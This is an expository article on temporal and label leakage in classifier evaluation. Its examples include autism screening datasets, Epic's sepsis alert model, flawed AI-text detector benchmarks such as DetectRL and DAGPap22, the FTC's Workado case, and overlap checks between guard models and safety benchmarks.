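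Even 0.766 is too high. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, against 30% of the older group, so a model could do fairly well by using age to identify which dataset a record came from. When Ben Ammar and Karamti trained and tested on each dataset separately, the AUC was 0.615 for the toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. When they combined the datasets but removed age, it fell to 0.536, close to chance.

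A model can legitimately use questionnaire answers to predict autism if the label comes from another source. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a 2025 study by Sollis, Wall and Washington that did this and tested its predictions against clinicians' diagnoses. On the public datasets, however, a model with 100% accuracy has only learned to add up ten answers and compare the total with a cut-off.

Safety classifiers are exposed to this problem whenever developers label their data automatically. If a developer marks every post that an existing filter scores above 0.8 as unsafe, then trains and tests a new classifier on those labels, 98% accuracy means that the new classifier agrees with the filter 98% of the time. Both could be wrong about the same posts, and a test set labelled by the same filter wouldn't reveal those errors, however recent the posts are.

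### How common the fault is

The 40% figure from Ramadan and colleagues applies to frequently cited studies that used one hospital's data. They suspect that the fault is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where documentation is usually worse and outsiders can't check the work, but they say they have no evidence for this. The fault could also be less common there, because researchers inside a hospital can ask staff when they enter the codes and may have time stamps that MIMIC lacks. Nobody can test either guess without access to the private data.

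A review of chronic kidney disease research gives some idea of how common timing problems are beyond MIMIC. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, examined 169 studies published since 2021. They counted a study as predicting the future only if it had an identifiable starting point, used inputs available by then, and predicted a later outcome over a meaningful period. Only 46 studies (27%) had a component that met these conditions, and none of those were based on public benchmarks. Another 122 (72%) classified disease already present, using measurements taken around the time of diagnosis.

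Most of those 122 studies may contain no leakage, because detecting a disease that a patient already has is a reasonable goal, but calling it early prediction is misleading. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease mainly from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine, so a model that receives both from the same visit can come close to repeating the diagnosis. Suleiman and colleagues searched only one database, and their count depends on how clearly each study described its timing. Still, the count suggests that many medical researchers use the word "prediction" without specifying when the prediction is made.

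### Fixing the moment of prediction

Ramadan and colleagues recommend first choosing the moment of prediction, then checking whether a user would have each input by then. The answer depends on when the model will run. A blood test from the second day of a hospital stay is a leak in a model that makes one prediction at admission, but a legitimate input in a model that makes a new prediction every morning. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) similarly argues that the usual "no time machine" rule is too simple, and that developers also need to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

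The dates in the data can mislead even a careful developer. Some American hospital records mark a diagnosis as "present on admission", but this doesn't solve the problem with ICD codes, because coders make that judgement later, after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to go by the time at which the record system stored each item. If a nurse takes a blood sample at 8:00 and the result reaches the system at 11:00, a model that runs at 9:00 can't use it, even though the sample is dated 8:00. Going by storage time will sometimes exclude things that the doctors already knew but hadn't typed in, but it is the right choice because the model has only the record to work with.

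Free text needs additional checks. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) discuss models that predict deterioration or death from the notes of intensive-care staff. Notes about a dying patient may mention comfort care, a family meeting or bereavement support, which follow from a decision the staff have already made. Martin-Loeches and Cai want researchers to check that each note was written before the moment of prediction, and to search for wording about decisions made after that moment. They also ask for results with the last 24 hours of each stay removed, and with the last 48 hours removed. As they acknowledge, this test is crude, because the final two days also contain real warning signs. A large drop in performance would show that the model depends on the last notes but would not show the reason.

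Copying can also make the information in a note older than the note's date. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a hospital audit in which 92.7% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied passages. A note stored on Tuesday may therefore describe the patient's condition on Monday. Such information is stale, but using it isn't leakage.

Finally, Ramadan and colleagues propose that every paper include a short "variable availability statement". It would name the source of each group of inputs, state the assumptions about when they become available, and explain how this fits the intended use. They designed it for clinical models, but it would suit content classifiers just as well. For a safety classifier that has to judge a forum post at the moment a user submits it, the core of an (invented) statement might look like this:

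| Item | When it becomes available | Usable as an input? |
|---|---|---|
| Text as the user submitted it | At submission | Yes |
| Text from the forum's archive | After any edits by the user or moderators | Only if the archive keeps the first version |
| The user's past violations | At submission | Yes, if the count stops there |
| Complaints from other users | Hours or days later | No |
| The moderators' verdict | Days later | No, it is the label |

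The label needs its own entry in the statement, giving the date someone recorded it and the date from which it was true. A statement that covered only the inputs would not have caught the error in the hypertension study, because it would have correctly listed the prescriptions as available in 2013. For the people already taking lisinopril, the label's two dates could have been years apart, and Ye and colleagues would have had a reason to exclude them.

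## Sepsis alerts: from internal claims to prospective validation

Like the hypertension model, the Epic Sepsis Model used inputs that were available on time but still made its performance look better than it was. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software in many American hospitals, released the model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient was about to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

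Version 1 is a logistic regression that Epic built on data from three health systems. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it turns a patient's vital signs, test results, medication and other records into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggests a value between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### Version 1 in other hospitals

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. It flagged 18% of all patients, and 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

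In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traces the gap to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

An earlier study with an Epic employee among its authors, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), contained a hint of this. It also used billing codes to define sepsis and found an AUC of 0.73 in five Colorado hospitals. But the score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Part of the delay may have been because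 the model didn't run in the emergency departments.

Epic objected that the Michigan study had left out the fine-tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Singh thought Epic had defined sepsis differently, not miscalculated. The model's performance also varied by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUC of 0.65, but in one of those studies the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The other two studies both took place at the Michigan hospital, in overlapping periods, so the pooled figure rests on fewer independent tests than it seems to.

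Version 1 also did badly in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023 and counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours. Sensitivity was 14.7%, and 7.6% of the alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero, because half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The 14.7% figure overstates sensitivity, because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had sepsis and an alert, but whose sepsis did not begin within six hours after the alert. Timely alerts occurred in 550 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, or 10%.

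### Echoing a clinician's suspicion

Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor, so the patient's score jumps at 10:15 and triggers an alert. At 13:00 the patient's organs start to fail, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would count the alert as almost three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis when it arrived. A variable availability statement wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the order was in the record at 10:15.

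Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much version 1 depended on such cases. They took 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked up when clinicians had first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues then calculated the AUC from each patient's highest score, ignoring scores after various cut-offs:

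| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Only those before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Only those before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The model produced all these scores during normal hospital operation, so none of them could have used future data. Changing only which scores to count lowered the AUC from 0.87 to worse than guessing.

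Reliance on clinicians' orders could explain the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, but so could the smaller amount of data available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If Epic's model lost the same 0.09 because the task was harder, the remaining 0.06 would be due to the orders. This is a rough estimate, since the two models may not lose the same amount when predicting earlier. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said only that the team suspected some of the inputs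 encoded clinicians' suspicion.

A safety classifier that rescanned forum posts every hour and counted user complaints would likewise identify harmful posts mostly after people had noticed them.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. Epic also replaced the logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees.

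Andrew Wong, who had led the 2021 test, then worked with researchers at four health systems to test version 2 prospectively. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 visits between August 2023 and March 2025. Data collection began at each site right after it installed version 2, which it had already tuned on its past patients. Version 2 triggered the alerts, while version 1's scores were calculated and stored without being shown to staff. Both versions scored the same patients every 15 minutes, so a difference in patients can't explain a difference in their results.

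The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and a marked decline in organ function. They ignored scores after a patient met the criteria, and compared the sites at the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases. In the last two rows of the table, each score counts as a separate prediction.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
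|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC per visit, before clinicians' first sign of suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AUC per prediction, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| High scores followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

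Version 1 had per-visit AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Epic, the developer, had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and this time the results supported its claim.

The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting those cases as misses would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%.

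The AUCs also depend on which patients are included. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of version 2 on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, most of whom are easy to give a low score. The 2021 study covered only admitted patients, so its AUC of 0.63 isn't directly comparable with the new figures.

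An Epic spokesperson responded to Patel and colleagues' review in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that researchers had independently validated the current one. That is a fair defence of version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 and 95 had moved to version 2, according to Epic figures from August 2025 cited by Wong and colleagues.

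### Moving the event time

Wong and colleagues repeated the test on version 2 to see whether its predictions relied on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. For each patient with sepsis, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture. If it came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, they moved the event time back to that order and ignored all later scores. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients whose sepsis the model detected, the median warning before the first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. This is good evidence that version 2 does more than repeat what clinicians have already concluded, though orders are an imperfect sign of suspicion. A worried nurse might check a patient more often well before anyone orders a culture, and the model could use the extra entries.

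The corresponding check by Dutta and colleagues is less convincing than it first appears. They tested version 2 against three definitions of sepsis and found AUCs of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. They then kept only the scores from before an order for blood cultures, intravenous antibiotics or a lactate test, and concluded that performance did not degrade significantly under any definition.

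For Sepsis-3, however, they had already set the onset at the first culture or antibiotics, so cutting off scores at those same events could hardly change the AUC. The Medicare definition is a better test because its onset depends on signs of inflammation and organ failure. Under that definition, the AUC fell slightly. The lactate cut-off lowered the Sepsis-3 AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision also improved, which suggests that this cut-off changed the mix of patients too, perhaps by leaving mostly those ill enough to need the test. The drop therefore doesn't prove that version 2 relies on lactate orders, but it does conflict with the claim that nothing changed.

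### Scoring per patient and per prediction

A patient who stays for ten days gets 960 scores. Most studies reduce these to one result per patient by taking the highest score before sepsis, or before discharge if the patient didn't develop sepsis. Staff, however, have to respond to alerts as they come. Testing per prediction means checking, for each score, whether sepsis followed within a fixed time. With a four-hour limit, Wong and colleagues' AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis.

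Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Version 2 ran there silently and without local tuning. Its AUC fell from 0.86 per patient to 0.62 per prediction, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53. False alarms early in a stay had silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

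Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-patient method relies on knowledge of the future. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, a period that nobody can identify until sepsis occurs. Any false alarms earlier in the stay were not counted. Using this window is temporal leakage in the evaluation, and it can inflate the AUC even when all the model's inputs are legitimate. Patients without sepsis also had fewer chances to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

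The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours and so had far longer to reach a high score. That may be why version 1 seemed to do worse than guessing.

Guard models that check every message in a conversation also have two false positive rates, one per message and one per conversation. If such a model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations will contain at least one false flag.

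### What the improvement can be attributed to

Version 2's lead over version 1 doesn't measure leakage, because Epic changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the role of antibiotic orders at the same time, and the sites tuned only version 2. The test also used the sepsis definition on which Epic had trained version 2, which gave that version an advantage. Isolating the effect of the antibiotic orders would require training two copies of one model that differ only in those inputs and testing both on the same patients.

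Live alerts may also have improved version 2's results. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient's organ function has also worsened, the visit counts as sepsis and the alert as correct. Version 1's silent scores couldn't influence doctors. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They found that sepsis rates stayed level after the switch from version 1, which had also been triggering alerts at the same sites. The AUCs from the two silent tests, 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at Tufts, are also within the live test's range, so the effect was probably small.

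The same definition misses patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. They count as healthy, so flagging one counts as a false alarm, even though these are the patients an alert could help most. Likewise, a safety classifier tested on an older filter's labels is penalised for catching harmful posts that the filter missed.

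## Dataset audits: where the texts in detector benchmarks came from

Most published scores for AI-text detectors come from benchmarks, which are public collections of human and AI texts. A provenance audit traces where those texts came from, when they were produced, how they were labeled, and whether training and test items overlap. Researchers could find leaks in hospital data by checking when staff entered each item. For a text benchmark, it helps to check how the human and AI texts were collected and processed, because any difference in handling can reveal the label.

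### Chatbot phrases in DetectRL

DetectRL, a benchmark from 2024, contains 56,000 texts from four generators, including academic abstracts, news and reviews. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, read a sample and noticed leftovers from the chats that had produced the texts. Many abstracts opened by announcing themselves ("Here is a 10 sentence abstract…"). Some "reviews" were refusals, in which the chatbot apologised for not wanting to write anything negative. Dingfelder and Riess then wrote search patterns for five kinds of leftover and counted the matches:

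| Generator | Texts with leftovers | Share | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 98.5% | Opening phrase (13,261) |
| PaLM | 4,252 | 30% | Refusal (1,703) |
| Llama-2-70b | 1,990 | 14% | Opening phrase (1,352) |
| ChatGPT | 287 | 2% | Word naming the task (264) |

The counts are slightly too high because a pattern for words such as "review" also matches some texts that should not be counted. This hardly affects the Claude figure, which includes only eight such matches.

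To test whether a detector would use the leftovers, Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa to separate Claude's texts from human ones. It classified 99.9% of the test texts correctly. They then put the sentence "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human texts. The detector flagged 492 of them as AI-generated, so its accuracy on these texts was 12.1%. A second RoBERTa, trained after they removed the leftovers from the data, still got 97.1% right.

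The benchmark's own test could not have revealed the problem, because a random split leaves about the same share of leftovers in each half. A bigger test set would only measure the same inflated accuracy more precisely. A statistical test for texts seen in training would find nothing, because every test text can be new.

It is less clear how much the leftovers raised the score. The added sentence made the detector flag a human text, but the detector may not have needed such a sentence to recognise AI text. In another experiment, Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa on Claude's abstracts and tested it on other kinds of text and other generators. The AUC was 0.878 before and after they cleaned the test texts, so the detector must have learned other signs of AI authorship too. Cleaning the test texts may have made no difference partly because the other generators had fewer leftovers to remove.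 Training on cleaned abstracts gave slightly lower AUCs, 0.846 and 0.854. Dingfelder and Riess left a rerun of the full benchmark to future work, so the audit shows that a detector uses the shortcut, but not how much the shortcut inflated DetectRL's published results.

### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Differences in formatting are harder to spot by reading. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, audited ten sets of scientific texts from six benchmarks. Three of the sets contain abstracts from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, whereas the generators returned each abstract as one long block. In two of the three sets, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the AI abstracts.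 In one of those two sets, the rule "a double space means human" was 99% accurate.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and comma frequency, and gave it no words. On the arXiv sets, its F1, averaged over the two classes, was between 0.95 and 1.00. It fell to about 0.75 after they standardised the spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes. On the other seven sets, standardising changed almost nothing. Two of the benchmarks had negligible formatting differences, but a model that counted words could still separate the classes almost perfectly. High scores on those two may reflect a real difference between human and AI prose, at least for the generators they include.

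A fault in the data doesn't inflate every detector's score equally. After training on the arXiv sets, DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, scored 0.77 to 0.82 on them, well below the simple regression. The software that splits text into pieces for DeBERTa discards extra white space, so that clue never reaches the model.

Line breaks can affect a detector that was not trained on these benchmarks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested a public ChatGPT detector of this kind by re-wrapping AI abstracts to look like the human ones, without changing a word. As a control, they re-wrapped the same abstracts in the AI style. The detector had originally caught fewer than half of the AI abstracts. Among those it had caught, it missed 42% to 58% more with human-style line breaks than with the control. The paper's summary gives 20% to 27%, but that range matches the average drop in the detector's score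 over all the AI abstracts.

Standardising the format before training also helped detectors perform better on other benchmarks. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained detectors on the faulty sets and tested them on sets without the fault, the average F1 was 0.33, the score a detector would get on a balanced test by giving every text the same label. Standardising the training texts raised the average to 0.65, although cleaning had made no difference to the AUC in the DetectRL experiment.

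The three arXiv sets are also related. The first comes from M4, a 2024 benchmark. The SemEval-2024 competition built on M4, and COLING-2025 extended that data with newer generators. COLING-2025 fixed the double spaces but not the line breaks, which remained in 91% of the human abstracts and 26% of the AI ones. A developer who trained on M4 and tested on SemEval-2024 might think the test data was independent, but many of the human texts have the same origin.

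### A competition with hidden labels

The publisher Elsevier and Cyril Labbé of Université Grenoble Alpes ran DAGPap22, a contest to detect machine-generated passages in scientific papers, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. As is usual in competitions, the organisers withheld the test labels so that teams couldn't train on the answers. Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues merged passages from nine sources, two human and seven "fake", then put 5,327 passages in the training set and 21,310 in the test set, with about 69% fakes in each (*Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers*, 2022). The winning teams had F1 scores above 99%.

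Some of the sources were easy to recognise. A simple model based on word frequencies correctly classified nearly all the machine-written summaries, probably because the summarising program began most of them with phrases like "This paper is focused on". A detector could learn the program's phrasing even with the labels hidden, because its summaries were in both halves. The organisers also made many fakes by summarising, paraphrasing or continuing the genuine abstracts, and they don't mention keeping each abstract and its derivatives in the same half.

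The texts' ages may also have helped the word-frequency model. One group of fakes came from retracted papers in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, and the matching human passages came from earlier issues. The model correctly classified 97% of the retracted passages, which surprised the organisers. It may have picked up newer topics as well as signs of machine writing, but the organisers didn't test this.

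The age of the human texts could matter in newer benchmarks too. Those in PAN 2025 come largely from fiction, including Project Gutenberg books, most of which are old enough to be out of copyright. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built a detector from 30 linguistic features. Its F1 was 0.97 on PAN and 0.80 on COLING-2025. They found that the most influential features differed markedly between the two datasets and concluded that detectors often learn a dataset's style. They didn't measure how much of that style was due to the age of the texts.

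Domenic Rosati, who led DAGPap22's winning team, assembled SynSciPass, a new collection of 110,474 scientific passages, and used it to test a detector trained on the competition data (Rosati, 2022). The detector's F1 was 99.6% on DAGPap22 and 31.4% on SynSciPass.

The 31.4% is an F1 score. One of the organisers (writing as yorko) called it worse than random in a blog post, *Is the 99% accuracy claim in detecting chatGPT-generated content really trustworthy?*, and noted that reversing the detector's answers would give 68.6%. That reasoning works for accuracy but not for F1. Only 9.5% of the passages in SynSciPass are machine-made, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 17% for the machine class. Rosati doesn't say which kind of F1 the comparison uses, but the precision and recall reported for another test in the same table fit the F1 of a single class, apparently the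 machine one. If so, the detector did badly but better than guessing.

The change in the proportions of human and machine text exaggerates the drop. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine passages and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. Its F1 would be about 87% with DAGPap22's mix and 31% with SynSciPass's, although its error rates are the same. The two collections also define machine text differently. About a quarter of the machine passages in SynSciPass are machine translations, which DAGPap22's organisers left out because modern translations looked almost identical to the originals.

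Unfamiliar generators probably account for some of the drop too. When Rosati trained a detector on SynSciPass without the passages from one generator, BLOOM, its F1 on BLOOM's passages fell from 96.3% to 28.0%, which reflects distribution shift rather than leakage. The 99.6% was a poor guide to performance on other scientific text, but the difference of 68 points doesn't measure how much leakage inflated it.

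### How training data changes the ranking

Comparisons of detectors also depend on the choice of data. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, ran 15 versions of six public detectors on seven test sets from four benchmarks, after checking that none of the test texts had been in the training data. All 15 had an AUC of 0.60 or less on at least one test set, and 14 had at least 0.82 on another, so a seller could make almost any of them look good by choosing the test set. One version of DeTeCtive, trained on the MAGE benchmark, had an AUC of 0.95 on MAGE and 0.50 on a set of reworded texts from a different benchmark.

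Stowe and Patil also trained RoBERTa four times, each time on 10,000 texts from a different benchmark. They then ran the four detectors on human writing from elsewhere, including 5,000 school essays and the collected posts of 5,000 users of X:

| Training benchmark | Essays wrongly flagged | X users wrongly flagged | AI texts caught in the seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4GT | 7% | 50% | 82% |
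| H3C+ | 31% | 0% | 83% |
| MAGE | 46% | 97% | 91% |
| RAID | 96% | 85% | 91% |

The four detectors have the same design and the same amount of training data, yet their false positive rates on essays range from 7% to 96%. The detector that does best on essays wrongly flags half of the X users, and the one that does best on X users wrongly flags almost a third of the essays. Some of the variation may come from the shared threshold of 0.5, which can be strict for one detector and lenient for another.

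Detectors usually did better when trained on the same benchmark they were tested on, with an AUC averaging 0.06 higher than with the best alternative. But on two MAGE test sets designed to be unfamiliar, detectors trained on other benchmarks did much better than those trained on MAGE.

### A trend that looked like an effect of time

The mix of generators in the training data can make a detector's performance appear to depend on when a generator came out. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built a collection of English and Russian texts with more safeguards than DAGPap22. They filtered out common refusals and formatting marks, balanced the lengths of the human and AI texts, and kept human and AI texts on the same topic in the same split. Some texts mix human and AI passages, and the detector has to find the AI ones.

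Tolstykh and colleagues plotted one detector's F1 on these mixed texts against each generator's release date and found that it rose by 0.11 per year. Model size and training exposure may explain this rise, because the oldest generators in the test, ruGPT from 2022 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama from 2023, were small open models that had rarely appeared in the training data. The detector's F1 was 0.48 for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 0.83 for the big commercial ones, which supplied 96% of the mixed test texts. A second detector showed a weaker trend that could easily have been chance.

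Tolstykh and colleagues attribute the trend to the training mix, which is the most likely explanation, though the small models contributed only 32 test texts. A proper test would compare generators of similar size and availability from different years, which their collection doesn't allow. A study that finds newer generators harder to detect needs the same check, because the detector may have seen fewer examples of them in training.

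The safeguards didn't make LLMTrace's scores valid for other collections either. The best classifier for whole texts was 98.5% accurate on LLMTrace's test set, but on MAGE its average accuracy over the two classes was 68%, compared with 96% for a classifier trained on MAGE.

### Workado's 98% claim

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over the advertised accuracy of its AI-text detector. Workado offered the detector mainly to marketers and other writers. It claimed that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used, without further training, a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half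 by ChatGPT.

*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje, lists 20,000 abstracts as training data and reports 98.2% accuracy for this type of model on research abstracts. The students also published results for other kinds of text. According to the complaint, the model's best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and it detected 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

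When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described the second figure as an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general-purpose content and quoted an official who compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is a true positive rate. A coin toss would also flag about half of the human texts, whereas the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of them, if both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The product still missed nearly half of the AI texts, so it was a poor way to check whether a detector would notice AI-written marketing copy.

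The Workado case doesn't show temporal leakage. The complaint says the students kept their training data out of their tests. Their figure may well have been right for research abstracts written by the ChatGPT of the time. The FTC says Workado applied that figure to a different kind of text and to generators the model hadn't been trained on, and misinformed customers about where the training data came from.

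Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, forbids it to make claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep records of where its test data came from, how it avoided overlap with the training data, and why the test data suits the expected use. Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already gave enough protection.

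These records would have exposed the mismatch between abstracts and marketing copy. They might not expose the faults in DetectRL or the arXiv sets, because the order covers differences in processing between training and test data, not between human and AI texts. It requires "timeliness" of the evidence but doesn't explicitly require a record of when people wrote the human texts or which generator versions produced the AI texts. An inspector would need both to check for temporal leakage.

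## Overlap tests: finding out whether a classifier has seen the test items

An inspector with access to Workado's data could check its records on overlap by searching the training data for the test items. Testers who lack that access have to infer overlap from a model's behaviour, which is much less reliable.

### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for runs of words that appear in both the test items and the training data. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open dataset for pretraining language models, describes a typical procedure. The developers convert the test items to lower case and a standard character set, split them into words and drop very common ones such as "the". They then list every run of 13 consecutive words, delete those from standard exam instructions, and look for the rest in the training data.

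Searching for shared runs of 13 words finds copies but misses many reworded ones. A 20-word prompt contains eight such runs, and all eight include the tenth word, so the search misses the prompt if that one word is changed. A prompt of fewer than 13 words has no runs to match.

Some developers therefore also search by meaning. They use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact copies, then for shared runs of eight words, then for pairs with an embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a step that judges whether a pair shares content or only style. The developers removed 0.09% of the samples they had collected for training after pretraining, but those samples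 matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked.

### A guard model's overlap with its benchmarks

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran such a search on their own safety classifier, a small guard model for Russian and English. They compared the test items with all 736,803 texts in their fine-tuning corpus. At least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions) overlapped with the corpus, as did 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety benchmark.

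Oblakov and colleagues had tried to keep Aegis out of the training data. Their first filter, which compared sequences of four characters, removed 92% to 96% of the candidate texts, so they replaced it with looser rules, which let Aegis prompts through. They tested their later search for overlap by putting test items back into the corpus, and the search found all of them. But it can't match texts across languages. It found only 0.07% overlap for the English prompt-injection set, even though that set is translated from the same source items as the Russian one.

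Oblakov and colleagues then rescored the guard model without the overlapping items. Removing 199 exact copies from Aegis left the model's F1 at 0.823, and a much stricter cut lowered it to 0.809. On the Russian set, the model had missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so removing items could hardly change the result. They rightly say that a stable score isn't necessarily independent of the training data. Their search also didn't cover the unreleased pretraining data of Qwen3-0.6B, the language model that the guard model is built on.

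In the same comparison, they flagged Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 because its training data derives partly from Aegis and overlaps with the benchmark's held-out items. The model had the highest F1 of 15 guard models on the Aegis prompts, though only by 0.01.

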